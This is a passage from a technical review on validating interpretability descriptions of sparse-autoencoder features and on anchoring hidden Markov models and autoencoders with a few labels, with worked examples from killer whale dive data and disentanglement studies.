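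These results don't show that the language models used the shortcuts. Each scorer on Neuronpedia had only 16 test items on which the centre rule gives the wrong answer, and the scorers got most of them right. Whether they used the number of marks is unclear.

Chen also tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, on simulation with 49 features. It averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's snippets and 0.331 on 64-token passages cut at random positions, where the centre position was uninformative. The passages also differed from the snippets in length and composition, so the cropping may not explain the whole drop. The two sets of scores ranked the features similarly (rank correlation 0.73), and the study did not show that the shortcut changes the ranking.

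When Chen gave Jev descriptions of other features, Jev's score on the random passages fell to 0.013, so it was clearly using the descriptions. Anyone who reports a score can run the same control and also report the best score possible without a description. A fuzzing score of 0.84 is impressive if the best score without a description is 0.5, but not if counting marks gives 0.97.

### Repeating the score

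A sound test should give a feature roughly the same score when someone repeats it with different examples. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* examined this for about 250 features from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. The researchers changed one part of the procedure at a time: the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the explainer or the wording of the description. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation,

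$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance between repeated scores of the same feature. A value near 1 means that each feature keeps its score. Values below 0.5 conventionally count as poor. The table gives Pythia first and Apertus second:

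| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Unlike fuzzing, simulation and detection remain reliable when only a description's wording changes, which suggests that their scores depend on its meaning. None of the three methods is reliable when the examples change, even if the new examples come from the same collection of texts.

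This instability doesn't show up in averages. Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four collections of texts while individual features' scores rose and fell. For simulation and detection, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance, or less, where chance is an average of 0.4 shared features between two random sets of ten from 250.

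The study also compared three types of SAE. SAE type explained less of the variation in scores than the four procedural choices combined, for every test and both models. For simulation on Pythia, the draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance and SAE type for less than 7%. If a paper finds one SAE slightly more interpretable than another from a single draw of examples, the difference may be due to which examples were drawn.

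Some of the variation is legitimate, because a feature for programming terms should behave differently on Wikipedia and on computer code. This can't explain the disagreement between the Pile and C4, two collections of general web text, whose top tens also overlapped less than chance would predict. A low ICC can also arise because the features have similar true scores, which leaves little to rank. Much of the variation between draws may be sampling noise, which longer tests would reduce. The study used one scorer and one layer of each model, so the percentages may not apply to other set-ups.

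The researchers recommend repeating the scoring on several draws before interpreting the scores. They suggest requiring an ICC of at least 0.5 and at least twice as much overlap between top features as expected by chance. Comparing the descriptions isn't enough, because their wording stayed similar even when their scores changed a lot.

### The same sentence in Serbian

A description can also be accurate on the texts that produced it but fail on others. A feature described as "political leaders" should respond to political leaders in any language the model understands. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and converting a sentence from one to the other changes only the letters.

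Karne used Gemma-3-27B and selected features that fired on both the English original of a sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. A language model then removed features whose descriptions concerned spelling, formatting or a particular language. The test was whether the remaining features would fire on other versions of the same sentence. This table gives the percentage of cases in which they did not:

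| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

At layer 53, features missed the Serbian sentences about four times as often as the English paraphrases. They missed the Cyrillic versions 1.35 times as often as the Latin ones. One feature described as "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. Karne suggests that features work best on the forms of a language that were most common in training. This explanation fits the pattern, but the experiment doesn't test it.

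The gap between English and Serbian is probably smaller than it looks, because Karne selected features that already fired on the English and Russian versions. This selection doesn't affect the comparison between the two alphabets. Karne also read each feature only at the last token of the sentence, so a "miss" includes cases where the feature fired on the skier's name but not on the last token.

Karne checked 60 misses by hand and judged that 92% of the descriptions fitted the feature's strongest examples at least partly. But only 58% of the missed sentences contained the described concept, even partly. For example, a feature described as "emergency preparedness" fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but not on the Serbian version. The description was already wrong about why the feature fired in English, so its failure to fire in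 Serbian wasn't a failure to detect emergency preparedness. Karne did this check alone, knowing which layer and alphabet each case came from, so the percentages are rough.

### Having experts diagnose the failures

*DECODE* has people judge the features instead of the texts. Three interpretability researchers used its software to examine 16,384 features of Gemma-2-9B and sorted each into one of five categories: the description is good; it misses a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix; it misses a context, such as a topic; the feature has no coherent pattern; or two features divide a concept arbitrarily.

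Comparing features side by side revealed problems similar to feature absorption. One feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature.

In about two hours each, the experts put 88, 85 and 106 features into a final category by hand. A classifier learned from their decisions and labelled the rest. To measure the quality of the labels, one of *DECODE*'s authors labelled the 233 features that at least one expert had categorised by hand. The measure was macro-F1, which calculates F1 for each category and averages the results, so that rare categories count as much as common ones:

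- The experts' manual labels scored 0.60, 0.65 and 0.63.
- The labels that the software propagated from them scored 0.29, 0.23 and 0.25.
- A set of fixed rules, with no expert involved, scored 0.36.

The author worked without seeing the experts' labels but did consult a language model's reasons for its own labels. These figures therefore measure agreement with one informed reader, not with an established truth. The comparison also puts the propagated labels at a disadvantage, because the 233 features came from those the software sent to the experts for being ambiguous. Propagation may work better on ordinary features, but nobody checked a random sample of them. One expert suggested that the software offer random samples for checking.

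Pooling the three experts' work raised macro-F1 to 0.62. At least one expert had labelled each feature in the reference set by hand, so the pooled result contained no propagated labels, and the higher score isn't evidence that those labels are accurate.

The rare categories show that the propagated labels can support few conclusions. One expert found three features whose descriptions missed a surface pattern, and the software extended that category to 70 features. Another found six, and the software extended the category to 1,187. For all three experts, incoherent features were the most common failure, at 43% to 46% of the total. *DECODE* treats this agreement as reliable, and it may be, but the experts also used the same software, automated scores and default settings. One default was a score threshold chosen so that roughly half the descriptions would count as good.

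The experts caught failures that the automated scores missed. The fixed rules identified only 10% of the incoherent features in the reference set and labelled 58% of them well explained. The experts' results, including their propagated labels, identified 67% to 87%.

### Asking about the text instead

It is easier to say whether a passage describes a court case than to say what is wrong with a feature. A description can therefore get a more independent test if people answer a question about the text and never see the feature:

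1. Turn the description into a yes-or-no question. "Legal disputes" could become "Does this passage describe a disagreement that somebody has taken to court?" Decide borderline cases, such as arbitration, in advance.
2. Fix the activation threshold, the length of the passages and the languages that the description should cover.
3. Draw passages at random from those on which the feature fires and from those on which it is silent. Don't search for passages that match the description or ask a language model to write some.
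4. Mix the passages and have people answer the question without seeing the activations. For some concepts, an instrument or an existing record can answer instead.
5. Compare the answers with the activations, weighting the two groups by their size.

Step 3 uses the activations to choose passages, but people still supply the answers. Short passages work best, since a long one may mention a court case far from the word that activated the feature. Marking that word solves this problem, but passages that did not activate the feature then need marks in similar numbers and positions. Otherwise, the people answering could learn the same shortcuts that Chen found.

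Suppose a feature fires on 2,000 of 100,000 passages. With 50 answers, the result might look like this:

| | Passages | Answered | "Yes" | Share "yes" (95% interval) | Implied number of court cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 2,000 | 25 | 20 | 80% (59–93%) | 1,600 (1,190–1,860) |
| Feature silent | 98,000 | 25 | 0 | 0% (0–14%) | 0 (0–13,400) |

The feature clearly has something to do with court cases. If the 20 "yes" answers had been spread at random among the 50 passages, the chance of all 20 landing in the top row would have been about one in a billion. The description is also right about most of the feature's firings, though the share could be as low as 59%.

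Recall is still very uncertain, as in the earlier example with 200 silent items, and could be anywhere from about 11% to 100%. It is fair to conclude that this feature usually fires on court cases, but not that it detects them.

Fifty answers are enough to reject a bad description but not to choose between two decent ones. If only eight of the 25 firings had fitted the description, the interval would run from 15% to 54%, so the description would be wrong about at least 46% of firings. Suppose a rival description fits the same 20 passages and two more. If the two descriptions were equally good, the rival would still be the better fit on both of those passages a quarter of the time.

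The five "no" answers are worth reading. If all five passages concern arbitration or strikes, "formal disputes" may be a better description, but it would have to be tested on new passages. If all 50 passages are in English, the result covers only English. Dividing them among five languages would leave five firings in each, too few to say much about any one language.

### What automated scores are good for

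Nobody will check every feature by hand, so for most features the realistic choice is between an automated score and no check. Fifty answers for each of 16,384 features would be about 820,000 answers, or roughly 2,300 hours of work at ten seconds each, and many dictionaries are much larger. Chen quotes estimates that scoring 100,000 features with a large Llama model, using 100 texts per feature, would cost $588 for detection and $3,600 for simulation.

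Automated scores are also informative. With the wrong descriptions, Jev's score collapsed and a small open model's fell from 0.194 to 0.019. Detection scores were fairly stable when the explainer or the wording changed. The scores are therefore useful for discarding descriptions that fail badly on several draws of examples, and for choosing which features a person should review.

People can then measure how far to trust the high scores by testing a random sample of the descriptions that scored well. For example, testing 40 descriptions with 50 answers each takes 2,000 answers, or less than six hours of work. If 30 of the 40 pass, then between 59% and 87% of all the high-scoring descriptions would probably pass the same test. The sample has to be random because people who check only descriptions that look suspicious won't learn how often a convincing one is wrong.

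## Adding a few labels to a hidden Markov model

Anchoring can repair a state that mixes two behaviours because it uses the labels during training, whereas naming leaves the model unchanged. Anchoring an HMM requires one extra factor in the likelihood, plus a weight if a few labels are to have much effect.

### Putting labels into the likelihood

The ordinary likelihood of a record is the matrix product $\delta P(y_1)\Gamma P(y_2)\cdots\Gamma P(y_T)\mathbf 1$. The diagonal of $P(y_t)$ holds the densities $f_i(y_t)$, which measure how well each state explains the depth and duration of dive $t$. Suppose some dives also have a label $z_t$, and let $g_i(z_t)$ be the probability that a dive in state $i$ gets that label. If the label depends only on the state, then state $i$ explains the measurements and the label together with density $f_i(y_t)\,g_i(z_t)$. Putting these products on the diagonal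 gives

$$p(y,z)=\delta\,P(y_1,z_1)\,\Gamma P(y_2,z_2)\cdots\Gamma P(y_T,z_T)\,\mathbf 1.$$

For an unlabelled dive, $g_i$ is 1 for every state, so the term is unchanged. Sidrow and colleagues call this a partially hidden Markov model.

If the labels are certain, $g_i(z_t)$ is 1 when the label is $i$ and 0 when it is anything else. With the states in the order resting, travelling, foraging, the diagonal for a dive labelled "foraging" is $(0,\,0,\,f_3(y_t))$. Any state sequence in which the whale is not foraging on that dive then has probability zero, however shallow the dive was.

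If the labels may be wrong, the $g_i$ form a table of error rates with one row per state, and the fitting procedure can estimate them along with the other parameters. Sidrow and colleagues recommend this when experts are unsure of their labels, but they treat their own labels as certain and leave uncertain labels to future work. A three-state model has six free error rates, which are a lot to estimate from a small labelled set. With a free table, a label that fits the model poorly can also be treated as a mistake. Worse, reordering the states and the rows of the table together leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the labels no longer fix which state is foraging. To prevent this, one can require that each state's own label be its most likely one, or measure the error rates separately, for example on dives with better evidence, and hold them fixed.

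Both versions assume that mistakes don't depend on the measurements. If annotators recognise deep foraging more easily than shallow foraging, that assumption fails.

### Three dives by hand

Suppose a whale makes two shallow dives and then a deep one. The model has two states, travelling and foraging. A travelling dive is shallow with probability 0.8 and deep with probability 0.2, while a foraging dive is shallow with probability 0.4 and deep with probability 0.6. The whale starts in each state with probability 0.5 and stays in the same state from one dive to the next with probability 0.8.

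Without labels, the calculation runs from left to right:

$$\delta P(y_1)=(0.5\times0.8,\;0.5\times0.4)=(0.40,\;0.20)$$

$$(0.40,\;0.20)\,\Gamma=(0.36,\;0.24),\qquad \text{times } P(y_2)=(0.288,\;0.096)$$

$$(0.288,\;0.096)\,\Gamma=(0.2496,\;0.1344),\qquad \text{times } P(y_3)=(0.0499,\;0.0806)$$

The entries of the final vector add up to the likelihood, 0.1306. The foraging entry is 62% of that total, so the deep dive is a foraging dive with probability 0.62.

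Suppose a drone films the whale feeding on the second dive. The label sets the travelling entry after that dive to zero, leaving $(0,\,0.096)$. The transition to the third dive gives $(0.0192,\,0.0768)$, and multiplying by $P(y_3)$ gives $(0.0038,\,0.0461)$. These entries sum to the likelihood, 0.0499, and the third dive is now a foraging dive with probability 0.92. A similar calculation from right to left updates the state probabilities for the first dive. The two passes together are called the forward-backward algorithm.

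If the annotator calls 90% of foraging dives and 10% of travelling dives "foraging", the label multiplies the two entries by 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0 and 1. The probabilities of foraging are then:

| | Dive 1 (shallow) | Dive 2 (shallow) | Dive 3 (deep) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Dive 2 labelled, 90% reliable | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Dive 2 labelled, certain | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

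Labelling one dive substantially changes what the model infers about neighbouring dives, because behaviour persists from one dive to the next. But these calculations keep the model's parameters fixed. In training, the labels also have to change the parameters, and they have much less influence on those.

### Why 5% of labels barely move the estimates

The joint likelihood splits into two parts,

$$\log p(y,z)=\log p(y)+\log p(z\mid y).$$

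In the example, the likelihood fell from 0.1306 to 0.0499, a factor of 0.38, which is the probability of foraging that the model gave dive 2 before the label was added. So the labels contribute only the log-probability that the model assigns to them, while every dive contributes to $\log p(y)$. With 106 labels and 2,169 dives, a parameter change that fits the depths slightly better can easily increase the likelihood more than one that fits the labels better. The exception is a label that the model had almost ruled out, because its log-probability is very low.

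A state's average depth shows the same effect. Suppose the foraging state currently contains 20 labelled dives with an average depth of 100 metres and 400 unlabelled dives with an average of 40 metres. If depth is normally distributed within each state, the updated mean is the average over all 420 dives, or 43 metres, which is 3 metres deeper than it would be without the labelled dives. The labels still determine which state is called "foraging", but they barely change the state itself.

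### Turning down the unlabelled dives

The solution of Sidrow and colleagues is to raise the terms for unlabelled dives to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal L_\alpha=\delta\,P(y_1,z_1)^{w_1}\,\Gamma P(y_2,z_2)^{w_2}\cdots\Gamma P(y_T,z_T)^{w_T}\,\mathbf 1,$$

where $w_t=1$ for a labelled dive and $w_t=\alpha$ for an unlabelled one. Similar weights already existed for mixture models, which are HMMs without the time order. There, each observation contributes a single number, and it is easy to raise a number to a power. In an HMM each observation contributes a matrix, $\Gamma P(y_t,z_t)$, and fractional powers of such matrices can be slow to calculate and hard to interpret. Applying the power only to the diagonal matrix $P$ avoids both problems.

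With $\alpha=1$, this is the ordinary partially labelled model. With $\alpha=0$, the term for an unlabelled dive is just $\Gamma$, so the dive counts as a step but its depth and duration are not used. Two labels five dives apart are still evidence about $\Gamma^5$, the probabilities of moving between states in five steps.

Values in between give each unlabelled dive a fraction of a vote. Let $n_i$ be the number of dives labelled $i$, and $p_t(i)$ the probability that unlabelled dive $t$ is in state $i$ under the current weighted model. With normal distributions, each round of fitting sets the mean of state $i$ to

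$$\mu_i=\frac{\displaystyle\sum_{\text{labelled } i}y_t+\alpha\sum_{\text{unlabelled}}p_t(i)\,y_t}{\displaystyle n_i+\alpha\sum_{\text{unlabelled}}p_t(i)}.$$

For the foraging state above, $\alpha=0.05$ makes the 400 unlabelled dives count as 20, and the mean becomes 70 metres. With $\alpha=0$, the mean is 100 metres.

As a side effect, the power makes the model rely less on each unlabelled dive during fitting and more on the tendency of behaviour to persist. For example, if a dive's depth is 16 times as likely under foraging as under travelling, $\alpha=0.5$ reduces that ratio to 4.

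Choosing the $\alpha$ that gives the largest weighted likelihood would be a mistake. For the three dives with a certain label, $\mathcal L_\alpha$ is 0.050 at $\alpha=1$, 0.097 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.20 at $\alpha=0$. It rises because raising a number below 1 to a smaller power makes it larger, not because the model is better. Theory doesn't give a value for $\alpha$ either. Weighted likelihoods have well-understood guarantees, but Sidrow and colleagues explain that these usually assume independent observations, which an HMM doesn't have.

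### Choosing the weight

Cross-validation chooses $\alpha$ by how well the fitted model predicts labels it hasn't seen:

1. List some candidate values. Sidrow and colleagues recommend at least 0, 1 and the number of labelled dives divided by the number of unlabelled ones. This last value makes the total weight of the two groups equal.
2. Divide the records into parts, called folds. Each fold should be a whole animal's record if possible.
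3. For each candidate, fit the model with one fold left out, starting from several random sets of parameters and keeping the best fit.
4. Run the forward-backward algorithm on the fold left out, with its labels hidden.
5. Repeat for every fold, compare the predicted probabilities with the hidden labels, and pick the candidate that predicts them best.

If a state has no labels, $\alpha$ can't be 0, because nothing would then determine that state's distribution. In Sidrow and colleagues' prey-capture model, for example, two of the six states had no labels.

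The procedure takes a lot of computation. Five candidates, 22 folds and 10 random starts require 1,100 fits, which Sidrow and colleagues ran in parallel on a computing cluster. They acknowledge that it is also noisy when labels are scarce. An unbiased score needs an outer set of folds, because the labels used to choose $\alpha$ can't also be used to test it fairly.

### The killer whale dives

Sidrow and colleagues applied this to 2,169 dives by 11 killer whales. They defined a dive as any period of at least 30 seconds below half a metre. Each of the three states (resting, travelling and foraging) had its own two-dimensional log-normal distribution over maximum depth and duration.

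Of the 106 drone labels, 83 were for travelling dives, and 71 of those came from one whale, A113. Only 23 labels were for resting or foraging. To spread the labels out, the researchers split each whale's record into two parts with equal numbers of labels, which gave 22 folds, and treated the two parts as independent.

The paper compares $\alpha=0$, 0.025, 0.049, 0.525 and 1. The value 0.049 was meant to balance the labelled and unlabelled dives. The paper's formula, labelled dives divided by unlabelled dives, gives $106/2{,}063\approx0.051$, while the printed 0.049 is $106/2{,}169$, the labelled share of all dives. The difference is too small to matter here.

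With $\alpha=0.049$, the AUC was 0.866 for resting, 0.926 for travelling and 0.955 for foraging. The travelling and foraging AUCs were the highest of any weight, and the resting AUC was comparable to or better than those at other weights. This weight also gave the best sensitivity for foraging and travelling, where sensitivity is the average probability the model assigns to the correct behaviour. The decoded records looked more like whale behaviour, with long runs of one dive type. This matches earlier studies that model killer whale behaviours as lasting from tens of minutes to hours. With $\alpha=1$, the model switched frequently between foraging and resting. It did better with $\alpha=0$, but still switched rapidly at times.

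The results for 0.025 and 0.525 were similar to those for 0.049, which casts some doubt on the idea that balance matters. At $\alpha=0.525$, the unlabelled dives still have a total weight of about 1,080, ten times that of the labelled ones. Perhaps 106 labels are too few to separate these settings. Or much of the benefit may come from the side effect of the power, since relying more on persistence would produce longer runs.

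Sidrow and colleagues also trained three ordinary classifiers on the labelled dives alone. The best of them, a support vector machine, was about as good as the weighted HMM for resting (AUC 0.89) and travelling (0.91), but it scored 0.38 for foraging, which is worse than guessing. Every version of the HMM scored above 0.9 for foraging, including the one with $\alpha=0$, which ignores the depths and durations of unlabelled dives in training. So the HMM's advantage over the classifier can't come mainly from the unlabelled dives. It more likely comes from the sequence, because the HMM can use neighbouring dives, while the classifier treats each dive separately. The foraging scores are all imprecise because there were so few foraging labels.

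A small $\alpha$ has a drawback that these scores can't show. A113 supplied 86% of the labelled travelling dives, so with $\alpha=0$ the travelling state mostly describes that whale. The unlabelled dives of the other ten whales would correct this, but $\alpha=0$ ignores them. Cross-validation won't reveal the problem, because A113 also supplies most of the travelling labels in the test folds.

The name "foraging" is also probably too broad. Adult Chinook salmon, which these whales hunt, also migrate in the top 30 metres of water. Sidrow and colleagues therefore think that the whales both dive repeatedly after salmon that are holding or hiding at depth and search at 10 to 30 metres while travelling. They warn that their foraging labels probably cover only the deep dives, and they sometimes found echolocation clicks during dives labelled "travelling". The AUC of 0.955 measures agreement with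 the drone labels, so it can't show whether the state includes shallow foraging. Giving the labels more weight ties the state more closely to deep foraging.

After fitting the model to all the data, Sidrow and colleagues estimated that the northern whales spent 26.8% of their time foraging and the two southern whales spent 32.0%. If the labels miss shallow foraging, both figures are probably too low, and the comparison could change if one population hunts near the surface more than the other.

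### When unlabelled data do harm

It may seem odd that ignoring 2,063 dives worked better than using them fully. More data should help, and they do if the model is right. Let $\ell$ be the share of observations with labels, and suppose for simplicity that the observations are independent. With plenty of data, fitting chooses the parameters $\theta$ that maximise

$$\ell\;\mathbb E[\log p_\theta(y,z)]+\alpha(1-\ell)\;\mathbb E[\log p_\theta(y)].$$

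If some parameters describe the world exactly, they maximise both the labelled-data term and the unlabelled-data term, so adding unlabelled data makes the estimates more precise.

If no parameters are exactly right, the model is misspecified, and the two terms usually have different maxima. The left-hand term is highest for parameters that fit the labelled states, and the right-hand term is highest for those that best fit the overall distribution of depths. With $\ell=0.05$ and $\alpha=1$, the right-hand term has 19 times the weight. Collecting more data of both kinds makes the estimates vary less around the same compromise between the two terms.

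For example, suppose a whale makes 1,000 travelling dives at around 10 metres, 900 travelling dives at around 50 metres and 100 foraging dives at around 70 metres. A two-state model gives each state a normal distribution of depth with a standard deviation of 10 metres, and 5% of each group has a label. Estimated from the labelled dives alone, the mean of the foraging state is 70 metres. But a single normal distribution this narrow can't fit travelling dives at both 10 and 50 metres well. With $\alpha=1$, the model fits better overall when one state covers the dives near 10 metres and the other covers everything deeper, even though the 45 labelled travelling dives near 50 metres then fit badly. The mean of the "foraging" state drops to about 52 metres, and roughly 90% of the unlabelled dives in it are travelling dives.

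The model of the real whale data is misspecified in at least one way, because its log-normal distributions give some probability to dives shorter than 30 seconds, which the definition of a dive excludes. Sidrow and colleagues don't show that this error caused the poor results at $\alpha=1$. They note that unlabelled data can make a classifier worse, citing *Unlabeled data: now it helps, now it doesn't* (2008) by Singh, Nowak and Zhu, and test the idea with simulations.

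In the basic simulation, a two-state process produced 2,000 observations, about a sixth of them from the rarer state. Each state's observations had a $t$-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. The distributions of the two states were one standard deviation apart. The researchers labelled 1% of the observations, fitted HMMs that wrongly assumed normal distributions, and measured AUC on new data. They repeated this for 100 data sets, then changed one setting at a time:

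| Change to the simulation | Effect |
|---|---|
| None | The best $\alpha$ was about 0.01, the share of labels |
| Nearly normal observations (100 degrees of freedom) | The best $\alpha$ approached 1 |
| States further apart | Every $\alpha$ did better, and 0.5 and 1 improved most |
| States more equal in frequency | The best $\alpha$ rose |
| 10% of observations labelled | The best $\alpha$ rose, but every $\alpha$ did very well |
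| Longer records | Median AUC rose, except with $\alpha=0.5$ or 1 |

The near-normal case supports the explanation most directly, because the model was almost correct and using the unlabelled data nearly in full worked best. The longer records also agree with the theory, since ten times as many observations and labels didn't fix the fits that gave unlabelled data a large weight. Sidrow and colleagues suggest the share of observations that are labelled as a starting value for $\alpha$, but advise checking it by cross-validation because the relationship is complicated and their simulations cover only a few kinds of misspecification.

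The separation between the states matters with complete labels as well. Ruiz-Suarez, Leos-Barajas and Morales (2021), in *Hidden Markov and semi-Markov models*, studied HMMs trained only on labelled data, in simulations and on accelerometer records from sheep. One weakness of an ordinary HMM is that it assumes a behaviour is most likely to last a single time step, with longer durations steadily less likely. They found that a misspecified model can still classify well unless the distributions of the states overlap heavily. With heavy overlap, the model has to rely on its assumptions to separate the states.

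Hughes and colleagues found the same dependence in structural monitoring, where the benefit of adding unlabelled measurements depended on how well the chosen distributions suited each data set. They had hoped these measurements would correct the bias that builds up when inspections concentrate on doubtful cases. One of their methods fits a mixture of Gaussians to labelled and unlabelled data together. Another takes the known condition of a structure at two inspections and uses the forward-backward algorithm to infer its condition in between.

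If a small $\alpha$ clearly does better in cross-validation, it is worth looking for the fault in the model before relying on the weight to compensate for it. In the example with 2,000 dives, splitting travelling into two states, one shallow and one deeper, would remove the conflict and make the unlabelled dives useful again.

### Seabirds, flies and mice

Labels for anchoring can come from sources other than video. Saldanha and colleagues (2023), in *Animal behaviour on the move*, combined several sensors to label the behaviour of red-billed tropicbirds and used the labels in an HMM of the birds' GPS tracks. Sidrow and colleagues cite that study as evidence that partial labels can improve an HMM considerably. They also describe a study of a grey seal whose labels came from its distance to known resting and feeding sites, and one of northern fulmars that assumed every trip begins in the same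 state. Like the rule-based "descent" labels for the whales, these suit training better than testing, because a seal's distance from a feeding site is calculated from its location, which a movement model also describes. A camera on the animal gives more independent evidence, and Larue, Farr and colleagues use GPS collars with video cameras to validate in this way in *Inferring behavioural states from tracking data with hidden Markov models*.

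The most direct comparison of training with and without unlabelled data comes from a more flexible relative of the HMM. Blau, Schaffer and colleagues (2024), in *A study of animal action segmentation algorithms across supervised, unsupervised, and semi-supervised learning paradigms*, assigned an action, such as walking or grooming, to each frame of a recording. In their model, each action $s$ has its own rule for how a hidden position $u_t$ moves,

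$$u_t=A_s u_{t-1}+b_s+\text{noise},$$

and the measured posture of the animal depends on $u_t$. The hidden position also affects which action comes next. A neural network reads a short window of frames and estimates the action.

The model uses labels in two ways. On a labelled frame, the known action replaces the network's estimate. That alone would not train the network to predict labels, so the training objective also includes a term that penalises wrong predictions on labelled frames. Blau and colleagues set the weight of this term to 100 after cross-validation, which increases the influence of the labels. Sidrow and colleagues instead reduce the weight of the unlabelled data.

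The baseline was the same network trained only on the labelled frames. The data were recordings of a fly, two groups of mice, and people walking, sitting and standing. The fly recordings had about a million frames, 1.6% of them labelled.

When the fly data contained only the positions of body parts, the model with unlabelled frames had a higher F1 at every number of labels. Adding each body part's speed improved both models and eliminated the advantage. In the other data sets, unlabelled frames could also help with position features but hurt once the features included velocity. With a fixed number of labels, extra unlabelled frames raised performance slightly for positions alone and lowered it for positions and speeds. The network trained only on labels, with speeds included, was the best model on all four data sets.

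The experiment shows that a gain from unlabelled data may only make up for poor inputs, so a few simple extra measurements, such as speed, are worth trying before building a more elaborate model. It doesn't establish why the better features made unlabelled frames harmful. Perhaps the labels alone were then enough to learn the actions, so the unlabelled frames added little, while the motion model's errors remained.

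Blau and colleagues also tried something close to naming. They trained an existing method, keypoint-MoSeq, on the fly data without labels, and it found 37 states. They named each state after the action it overlapped most in the training data, then scored the names on new recordings. The result was competitive, but both models trained with labels scored higher. All these scores measure agreement with the annotator's categories, which keypoint-MoSeq isn't designed to reproduce. The fly scores also come from stretches of recording that the annotator chose to contain a single action, so they don't test whether any of the models can detect when one action changes to another.

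## Adding a few labels to autoencoders

In an HMM, a reliable label rules out every state but one, but an autoencoder's features are continuous numbers, and knowing that an object is large doesn't determine what any of them should be. Researchers can therefore train many autoencoders without labels and use the labels to choose which one to keep. They can also add a term to the loss that penalises a particular feature for disagreeing with the labels.

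### Choosing a model or training it

Locatello and colleagues compared these two uses in 2019 by training over 52,000 models on four sets of images: flat shapes, cars, toys and computer-generated scenes. They used 100 or 1,000 labelled images from each set. Each label gave the value of every factor behind its image, such as size, colour and viewing angle. They also tried the damaged labels described earlier, which were coarse, noisy (10% random) or partial (only two factors).

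To choose among models, they first trained VAEs without labels, maximising

$$\mathrm{ELBO}-\beta R_u.$$

The ELBO (evidence lower bound) is the ordinary VAE objective given earlier. $R_u$ is an extra penalty that needs no labels, such as one on statistical dependence between coordinates. For each of four VAE-based methods, they trained 36 models, using six random seeds for each of six penalty strengths, and kept the one that scored best on the labelled images.

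The score that worked best was the mutual information gap (MIG). Let $r_j$ be coordinate $j$ of the representation and $v_k$ the value of factor $k$. The mutual information $I(r_j;v_k)$ measures how much knowing the coordinate reduces uncertainty about the factor, and the entropy $H(v_k)$ is the total uncertainty. If $j_1$ and $j_2$ are the two most informative coordinates for factor $k$, then

$$\mathrm{MIG}_k=\frac{I(r_{j_1};v_k)-I(r_{j_2};v_k)}{H(v_k)},$$

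and the model's score is the average over all factors. For example, suppose brightness has four equally common levels, so its entropy is 2 bits. If one coordinate carries 1.6 bits about brightness and the next best carries 0.2, the gap is 0.7. If two coordinates each mix size and brightness equally, as in the rotated example earlier, both carry the same amount about brightness and the gap is zero. The MIG can therefore identify the mixed models that unlabelled data cannot. But it doesn't directly penalise a coordinate that carries two factors, as long as no other coordinate carries much about either of them.

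To use the labels in training, Locatello and colleagues added another penalty:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}-\beta R_u-\gamma R_s,$$

$$R_s=-\sum_{i=1}^{d}\Big[v_i\log\sigma(r_i)+(1-v_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(r_i)\big)\Big].$$

Here $d$ is the number of factors, each $v_i$ is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into that range. If an object's size is 0.75 on this scale, the size term is smallest when $\sigma(r_i)=0.75$. The sum ties each factor to the coordinate with the same number, so the names are fixed before training starts. The MIG only requires each factor to have some coordinate of its own, which the analyst identifies afterwards.

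Both uses worked with 100 labels, or 0.01% to 0.5% of the images. On the flat shapes, the MIG calculated from 100 labels ranked models in roughly the same order as most other measures did on 10,000 test images. Using 1,000 labels instead did little to improve selection.

Training on the labels usually worked even better than using them only for selection. Locatello and colleagues repeatedly drew a data set and a measure of disentanglement at random, and recorded which method came first. Half the methods had used the labels in training and half only for selection, so each group would win 50% of the time if the difference didn't matter. With 100 labels, the methods trained on them won 70.5% of the trials when the labels were exact, 67.5% when they were noisy and 64.8% when they were coarse. With partial labels, the two groups tied at 50.0%, and the methods trained on the labels won more often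 (62.6%) only when there were 1,000 labels.

These percentages are win rates, so they don't show how large the improvement was. They are still impressive because the training group put 90 of each 100 labels into the loss, which left only ten for choosing among 36 models with different values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

### Why these images suit the method

The researchers knew the process that generated every image and sampled from it directly. The factors varied independently, so large objects were as likely to be bright as small ones. The list of factors was complete, and so were the labels, except in the partial version. A random sample of 100 labels also covers most factors well. If a factor has eight equally common values, the chance that a particular value is missing from the sample is $(7/8)^{100}$, or less than 1 in 500,000.

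Real factors tend to be correlated, like depth and foraging. If large objects are bright in 95% of images, a coordinate that follows the average of size and brightness describes both quite well. Among 100 randomly labelled images, only about five would have size and brightness that don't match, and $R_s$ has to separate the factors using mostly those five.

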